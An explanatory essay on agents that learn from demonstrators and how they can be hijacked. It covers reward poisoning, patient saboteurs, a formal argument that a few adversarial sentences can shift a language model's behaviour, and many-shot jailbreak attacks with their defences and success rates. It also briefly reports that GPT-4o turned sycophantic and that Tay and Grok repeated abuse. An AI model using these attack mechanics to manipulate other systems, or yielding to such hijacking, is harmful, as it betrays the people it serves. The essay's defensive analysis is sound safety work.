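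The peers in these experiments pursued their own rewards without trying to mislead each other, and the payoffs they saw from others were real. But the results suggest where a saboteur could do damage. If a group's instructions all descend from one file, a flaw in that file could reach every agent, and a malicious agent might gain influence just by appearing at the top of a list. Testing this would require adding a peer with false payoffs or a harmful file to the same groups.

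### What if the signs of success are false?

Colour is a reliable signal in Ndousse and colleagues' game because the simulator sets it. Outside a simulator, demonstrators can often choose what others see. A gambler, for example, can show only winnings. Anyone who could change colour at will could easily exploit an agent trained to follow blue partners. If training included partners with false colours, the agent should learn to give colour less weight, but it would then also benefit less from honest signals.

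The usual alternative is for the agent to rely on its own rewards, as in the bandit method. This works only if nobody tampers with those rewards. In the example above, if an attacker falsified the learner's rewards so that its beliefs became 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the saboteur's score would rise to 0.487 and the expert's would fall to 0.083, the reverse of their earlier scores. Mirzaei and colleagues' tests added noise to what the learner saw others do, but did not alter its own rewards.

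This kind of tampering, known as reward poisoning, is a concern for any agent that learns from rewards within an episode while its weights stay fixed. One example is the decision-pretrained transformer, a network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. One proposed defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a second network to falsify the rewards as damagingly as it can, and train the first to find the best action anyway. This encourages the first network to use inconsistencies in the record instead of taking every reward at face value. But no training can reveal the best action if the attacker controls every reward and makes the false record look just like an honest record from a different task, so the defence has to assume some limit on what the attacker can change.

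### Partners that nobody thought of

Designers also have to decide which bad partners to include in training. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety, and note that developers often fail to do this even in image classification. An agent trained with erratic bots and anti-experts may never have encountered a chef with different tastes, or two people who agree on a lie.

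Adversarial training could help here as well. Designers could train a second agent to play the partner and reward it for misleading the learner, instead of listing bad partners by hand. This would uncover tricks that nobody had thought of, though it would miss any that the second agent could not discover or perform in the simulator. It could also make the learner too suspicious, since an agent that meets mostly saboteurs gains little by learning from anyone. The random oracles in Cook and colleagues' study had a similar effect.

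Another approach is to have the agent detect when a demonstrator is unlike those it trained with. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all did well in training and having the agent ask a person whenever the models disagree. Faced with an anti-expert, some models might follow and others might stop, which would prompt the agent to ask. But an agent that acts only when all its models agree may ask too often to be useful. And if every model has learned to follow, the agent will enter the wrong sphere without asking anyone.

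### When the consequences come late

The methods in this section all depend on quick feedback. The sphere games penalise an agent as soon as it enters the wrong goal, and a bandit gives a payoff after every choice. But when the flatmate leaves the freezer open, the food spoils hours later, and the robot may never learn why. The robot may get no feedback at all if the harm falls on someone it doesn't observe, such as a guest who becomes ill after going home.

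Delay would also weaken a signal like the colour. If the penalty for a mistake arrived 100 steps late, the partner would keep its good record until then, and could add to it, while others copied the mistake.

Part of the answer may be to learn from consequences that carry no immediate reward. Ndousse and colleagues trained their agents to predict what they would see next, and found that agents without an extra training target of this kind did not learn from experts at all. A robot that could predict that food will melt in an open freezer would not have to wait for a complaint. But the networks in that study predicted only one step ahead in a small grid, and predicting hours ahead in a house is far harder. Where prediction fails, the robot can keep to actions it can undo, or ask before it copies an action whose effects it won't see.

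### The patient saboteur

An agent that has learned to trust demonstrators who behave well gives a saboteur a reason to behave well at first. The test by Mirzaei and colleagues doesn't show how their method would handle this, because the expert that got worse did so gradually and ended up acting randomly rather than maliciously.

Even this tactic partly defeats itself in a bandit, because while the saboteur behaves well, it leads the learner to the best option and the learner records the payoffs. When the saboteur starts to mislead, the learner's own experience already contradicts it. The DeepMind agent also had such experience to draw on when its expert went wrong halfway through an episode, but did not use it. An agent trained with partners who sometimes turn bad would have had a reason to use that experience.

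The protection disappears if the saboteur waits for a new task. A demonstrator who puts the cutlery in the right drawer for months gives the robot no evidence about whether the freezer should stay open. If each honest demonstration saves the robot one unit of effort and the final false one loses it 100, the robot is still 50 units worse off after 50 honest demonstrations and the false one. Training could include such partners too, but the agent still could not detect the first betrayal on an unfamiliar task in advance. Training can teach it to rely less on a record earned on other tasks, for instance by copying freely when a mistake would be minor and reversible, and seeking a second source when a mistake would do serious damage.

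## Can a learner be easy to steer and hard to hijack?

An agent can avoid some bad demonstrators by copying less, but then it also learns less from the people it should learn from. Steerability is the rate at which an agent adopts behaviour shown by people entitled to direct it, and hijackability is the same rate for everyone else. Ideally, steerability would be 1 and hijackability 0. The DeepMind agent followed both the expert and the anti-expert, so both of its rates were high.

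Whether someone is entitled to teach an agent depends on what they are teaching as well as who they are. A guest may show a household robot how they like their tea, but not whom to let in at the front door.

### Why do the two rates rise together?

Let x stand for everything the agent can observe about a demonstration, including who appears to be giving it, what they do and what happens next. Let a(x) be the probability that the agent adopts the behaviour. Then

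steerability S = Σ a(x) P(x | entitled)

hijackability H = Σ a(x) P(x | not entitled)

The argument assumes that the agent can react only to what it observes, so a(x) can depend on who is entitled only through x. If entitled and unentitled people also look the same to the agent, meaning that each is equally likely to produce any given x, then the two sums are identical and S = H. Any change that makes the robot learn faster from its owner therefore makes it learn faster from a burglar by the same amount.

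The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes a badly informed agent, and designers can try to make it false. The gap S − H can be no larger than

½ Σ |P(x | entitled) − P(x | not entitled)|

which is 0 when the two groups look the same and 1 when the agent can always tell them apart. To open a gap, the agent needs information about the source, the content or the consequences of a demonstration. When the flatmate leaves the freezer open, the robot might recognise that the flatmate has no say over the freezer, know already that freezers should stay shut, or notice the food melting.

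Having the information is not enough, since the DeepMind agent received the penalties and kept following the anti-expert.

### What does an identity check buy?

This example uses invented numbers. An agent adopts whatever people show it, and 1 per cent of those people are hostile. Its designers add an identity check that passes 95 per cent of legitimate people and 5 per cent of hostile ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 demonstrations, each from a different person.

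| | Legitimate | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 9,900 | 100 |
| Passed by the check | 9,405 | 5 |
| Refused | 495 | 95 |

Hostile people now account for 5 of the 9,410 adoptions, or about 0.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before, but the agent also turns away 5 per cent of legitimate people. If one legitimate demonstration benefits the household by G and one hijack harms it by L, the check prevents 95L of harm and forgoes 495G of benefit, so it is worthwhile when L is more than about 5.2 times G. A robot learning where the mugs go would probably not need the check, because a misplaced mug does little harm, but one learning who may collect the children from school certainly would.

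The threshold depends on how common hostile people are. If only one person in 1,000 is hostile, a hijack has to do about 53 times as much harm as a demonstration does good before the check is worthwhile. The 5 per cent pass rate assumes that each attacker tries only once. Someone who keeps returning under new identities, with an independent 5 per cent chance each time, will more likely than not get through by the fourteenth attempt. The check also does nothing about legitimate people who are careless or unrepresentative.

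The average refusal rate can also hide who gets refused. Suppose that one legitimate person in 20 has an unusual voice, gait or way of working, and that the check refuses half of these people. If it also refuses about 2.6 per cent of the others, it refuses 5 per cent of legitimate people overall, and half of those refused are unusual. If unusual people are no more likely than anyone else to be hostile, checking them is worthwhile only when a hijack does about 52 times as much harm as a demonstration does good. A designer who looked only at the average would calculate a threshold of 5.2 and might conclude that the check was well worth using.

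### Can a long enough prompt always win?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a formal reason to doubt that training alone can keep a language model's hijackability low. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence gets a behaviour score between −1 and +1.

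As in the formula by Arora and colleagues, a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad writer, here by P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt). An attacker therefore fills the prompt with sentences that P₋ would be likely to write and P₊ would not. Each one raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some amount β on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The number γ is negative and marks how bad P₋ is at the very least, while ε is a margin that the attacker can make as small as they like.

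Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour rarer gives little protection. For models in Meta's Llama family and two mild traits, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, the researchers estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences when log 1/α is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. The bad writer is about 160,000 times rarer in the second case, but the attacker has to write only 2.4 more sentences.

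Some common safeguards also only lengthen the attack. If developers put a well-behaved text before the user's prompt, the attack must grow in proportion to the length of that text. If software generates n replies and keeps the best, the attacker needs (log n)/β extra sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand replies when β is 5. In a conversation, the model's refusals stay in the prompt and count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker must write enough to outweigh them.

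The researchers tried the method on Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat version. About three sentences were enough to make the chat version disagreeable too, and starting with a well-behaved text delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times smaller in the model before its safety training. They therefore conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, and so easier to prompt.

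The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Any model can be divided into a better and a worse part, but the proof also requires that P₋ stay bad after every possible prompt and that P₊ keep assigning low probability to the attacker's sentences, however many came before. Training could undermine the second condition. If a model has learned that a long run of bad answers may end in a good one, further bad answers need not increase the weight on P₋. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a β that shrinks as the prompt grows would change the result.

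Their figure of a few sentences also comes from mild traits in one family of models. Anil and colleagues found that a handful of insulting examples had no effect on Claude 2.0. A limit on prompt length could therefore help in some cases, if it is shorter than the prompt the attack requires.

The proof also covers only what the model will write, not limits on who can write to the model or separate software that blocks an action whatever the model requests. Where the proof applies, the prompt works equally well for anyone who can enter it. Designers who want a model that is easy to steer but hard to hijack therefore have to control who can enter text, or mark where the text came from in a way that its writer cannot forge.

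### Two defences against many-shot manipulation

Ackerman and Panickssery combined both kinds of protection, marking the source and training on the content. In a chat model's input, markers separate the user's words from the model's own. A many-shot attacker forges the model's side of many exchanges, but input cleaning removes the real markers from anything a user types, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Alongside this cleaning, they used the fine-tuning that made Llama 3.1 8B respond less to bad examples, and half of the bad conversations in that training had invented markers.

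After 48 examples of insults, the original model replied appropriately 3 or 4 per cent of the time, depending on which of two language models judged the replies. Cleaning alone raised this to between 27 and 46 per cent. Fine-tuning alone raised it to at least 97 per cent, and combining the two raised it to at least 98 per cent. On dangerous requests, cleaning alone worked nearly perfectly. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because such a small model could not interpret the invented markers. If so, a stronger model might benefit less from cleaning.

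The fine-tuned model could still learn harmless tasks from examples. In one test, it saw up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a string of the words "even" and "odd", and had to work out the rule without instructions. It did as well as the original model. The training had included some number-sequence puzzles to protect this ability. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous.

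In long, friendly conversations, judges who compared two replies side by side preferred the original model's in 52 to 59 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18 to 23 per cent, apparently because the fine-tuned model's style was plainer. When the judges rated replies one at a time, they found both models' equally appropriate. The researchers also projected that the fine-tuned model would start to comply with one set of dangerous requests at about 256 examples. That is about four times as much text as this model can read at once, but many newer models could read it easily.

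Chen and colleagues' software inserts one fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, between the user's question and the model's reply. It does not change the model's weights. The table shows how often an attack with 32 harmful examples succeeded on a standard set of dangerous requests.

| Model | No defence | With the added refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
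| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

Position matters a great deal. The same refusal reduced the success rate only to 58 per cent at the start of Llama's prompt, and to 42.5 per cent in the middle. Dai and Patel likewise found that harmful examples have more effect when they come last.

On four models, including two not in the table, success rates stayed at about 4 per cent or lower as the attack grew to 256 examples. If every example counted equally, as in the mixture of two writers, a long enough attack should outweigh one refusal. Either 256 examples were too few, or these models weight the most recent text so heavily that the formula does not describe them well.

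The refusal hardly affected ordinary use. Llama's average over seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and it refused 9.2 per cent of the harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0. Qwen's refusals on another test rose from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. A competing defence that retrained the model raised Llama's refusals on the first test to 28 per cent. None of these tests directly measures whether a model can still learn a new harmless task from examples, but Ackerman and Panickssery did test this.

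The exact benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues report Qwen's undefended rate with 32 examples as 39.5 per cent in their main results but 22 per cent in their test of longer prompts. They also used attacks that predate the defence, so none was designed to get round the added refusal.

Both defences show that a model can become much harder to manipulate without losing much of its usefulness. But they mostly separate good examples from bad by content, and the bad examples were openly harmful. A false but innocent-looking example, like the claim about bulls and the colour red that misled Gemini 3 Pro, would contain much less for them to detect.

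### Ranking sources by authority

A model can also treat text differently according to who wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from an application's developer, instructions from its user, and default guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. Web pages, quoted text, the output of software tools and the model's own earlier replies have no authority unless somebody higher up grants it.

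The model should gather all the instructions that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or that a later instruction of the same rank replaces. Under this ranking, the web page that a researcher edited to control the agent Ash would have had no authority, and neither would a researcher who was not Ash's owner.

The ranking works only if the labels are reliable. The application sets each message's label, so a user can't become a developer by claiming to be one, whereas somebody could become Ash's owner by changing a display name. But developers can insert replies that the model never wrote, and everybody who shares an account has the same rank. A family robot that treated all speech in the kitchen as coming from "the user" would give the flatmate the same rank as the owner.

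A demonstration also doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a model could refuse every order in a forged conversation and still shift towards the behaviour shown there. OpenAI tells the model not to let its earlier messages affect how it interprets higher-level rules, but whether it can comply depends on its training. The robot that Liang and colleagues trained managed something similar when demonstrations contradicted its instructions.

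OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is essentially unchanged, but that the new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. The new version also says more about using context. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may consider that the user once asked for predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the user correct it.

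Such inferences make a model easier to steer, because people don't have to repeat themselves. But an attacker who can plant a false preference in the model's memory can influence its later answers without giving an order. Showing these inferences to the user partly protects against this, because the user may notice a false one.

These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised guidelines, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

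### Limiting what a demonstration can change

Another approach is to let people teach the robot methods but not goals. The robot would keep a goal set by the people it serves, and adopt a new method only if it expected that method to serve the goal at least as well as its current method. It could learn a quicker way to stack plates from anybody, but would refuse to leave the freezer open because the food would spoil. An agent that followed this rule in the sphere game would have abandoned the anti-expert's route once it began receiving penalties.

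No published work appears to have tested this division between methods and goals in an in-context social learner. It requires an agent that can predict consequences, and the line between methods and goals is often unclear. The restaurant chef's use of salt could be a method of making food tasty or reflect a different goal for how food should taste. Some legitimate lessons are plainly about goals, such as when a household teaches the robot to keep meat and dairy dishes apart for religious reasons. Residents would therefore need to be able to teach goals even if visitors could teach only methods, and the robot would again have to tell residents from visitors.

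A simpler option is a fixed limit, such as a maximum force that no demonstration can make a robot exceed. Steerability and hijackability are then both zero for the forbidden behaviour. The limit creates no gap between the two, but it does little harm where legitimate people almost never want that behaviour. Liang and colleagues recommend limits of this kind for robots, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover software that enforces them without reading the prompt.

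The limits are hard to choose. A robot that always shut the freezer after five minutes would stop the flatmate, but also anyone trying to defrost the freezer. The revised Model Spec limits what an agent may do even for a legitimate user. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, and the model may not invent a death in the family.

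Learned changes could also expire unless somebody renews them. This limits how long one hijack can do damage, and it can make legitimate lessons last longer than hostile ones if legitimate people are more likely to be around to repeat them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident renews a lesson each week with probability 0.9 and a hostile visitor with probability 0.2. After three weeks, 73 per cent of the residents' lessons survive and less than 1 per cent of the visitors'. The rule would not hinder the hostile flatmate, who lives there and can renew lessons as easily as any other resident. Expiry also has to apply everywhere the agent stores what it learned, including files like the ones that carried Ash's false constitution from one conversation to the next.

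A robot that asks before adopting a surprising behaviour delays legitimate lessons it would otherwise refuse. In the earlier illustration, 590 people failed the identity check, 495 of them legitimate. Suppose the robot asks its owner about each of them, the owner always answers correctly, and each question does a twentieth as much harm as a demonstration does good. Asking is then worthwhile once a hijack does about 0.3 times as much harm as a demonstration does good, compared with 5.2 times for refusing outright. The advantage shrinks if the owner gets tired of questions and starts approving everything. The robot must also reach the owner through a channel the demonstrator does not control, since a saboteur would confirm a false lesson.

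OpenAI's examples suggest when a model might check a request with the user. In one, a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later requests a chocolate cake. Clubic reports that the model should check once, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for a child's class, it should not ask at all. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly, so that a later request could not so easily undo an earlier one. That would also slow a thief who had taken over the account, but it would make honest mistakes harder for the owner to correct.

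### Local customs or fixed values?

People who want agents to adapt point out that no developer can list every household's customs in advance. The agent will fill the gaps from its training, which probably reflects majority habits. OpenAI has moved some way toward adaptation. Infobae reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules because replies should suit the user's language, culture and individual preferences. In the revised Model Spec, OpenAI also tells models to follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

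People who prefer fixed values want to know before release what an agent will do, which testing cannot fully establish if the agent takes its values from its surroundings. Tay and Grok both repeated abuse they encountered in public. A custom can also be harmful even if everyone who follows it is sincere, as when most of a household agrees to treat one member badly. OpenAI promised in 2025 that, in products such as ChatGPT, adapting to local conditions would never override any rule ranked above a guideline, except where the law required it.

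Wolf and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that values fixed in a model's weights will hold against every prompt, but an agent that accepts any local custom will accept one that an attacker has staged. The company staff who choose the fixed values may also be as unrepresentative of a particular household as the visiting chef.

Much of the conflict comes from treating unusual behaviour as dangerous, which also rules out harmless minority customs. Potential harm is a better test. The robot risks almost nothing by respecting the separate toaster of someone with coeliac disease, so it can learn the habit without asking. Leaving a freezer open could ruin a week's food, so the robot should ask first, even if open freezers were common.

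That leaves habits that are both unusual and potentially dangerous. A resident might keep heart medicine in an unlocked bedside drawer because they may need it at night, but the robot has learned that medicine belongs in a locked cabinet. The resident could die if the robot moves the medicine, and a visiting child could die if the robot leaves it in the unlocked drawer. The robot should ask, but the resident will then have to explain a private matter that other residents never have to discuss. Lessons that expire would make this worse, because the robot's defaults suit everyone else and only the unusual resident would have to keep teaching it. The robot could avoid this by keeping a confirmed exception until the resident withdraws it, but a false exception that an attacker got confirmed would then persist too.
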